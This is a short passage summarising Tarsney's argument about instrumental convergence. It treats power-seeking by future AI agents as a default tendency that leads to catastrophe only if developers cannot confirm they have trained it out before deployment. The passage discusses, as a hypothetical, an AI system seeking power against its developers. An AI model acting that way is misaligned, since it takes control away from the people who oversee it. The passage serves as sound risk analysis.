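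Tarsney treats convergence as a default tendency, and doesn't claim that the goals of future systems will be random or close to random. He thinks the tendency leads to catastrophe only given further premises, including that developers can't be confident they have trained it out of a system before deploying it. He says it is unclear whether gaining that confidence will be hard. If it is, he thinks the exact probabilities hardly matter, because a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about.
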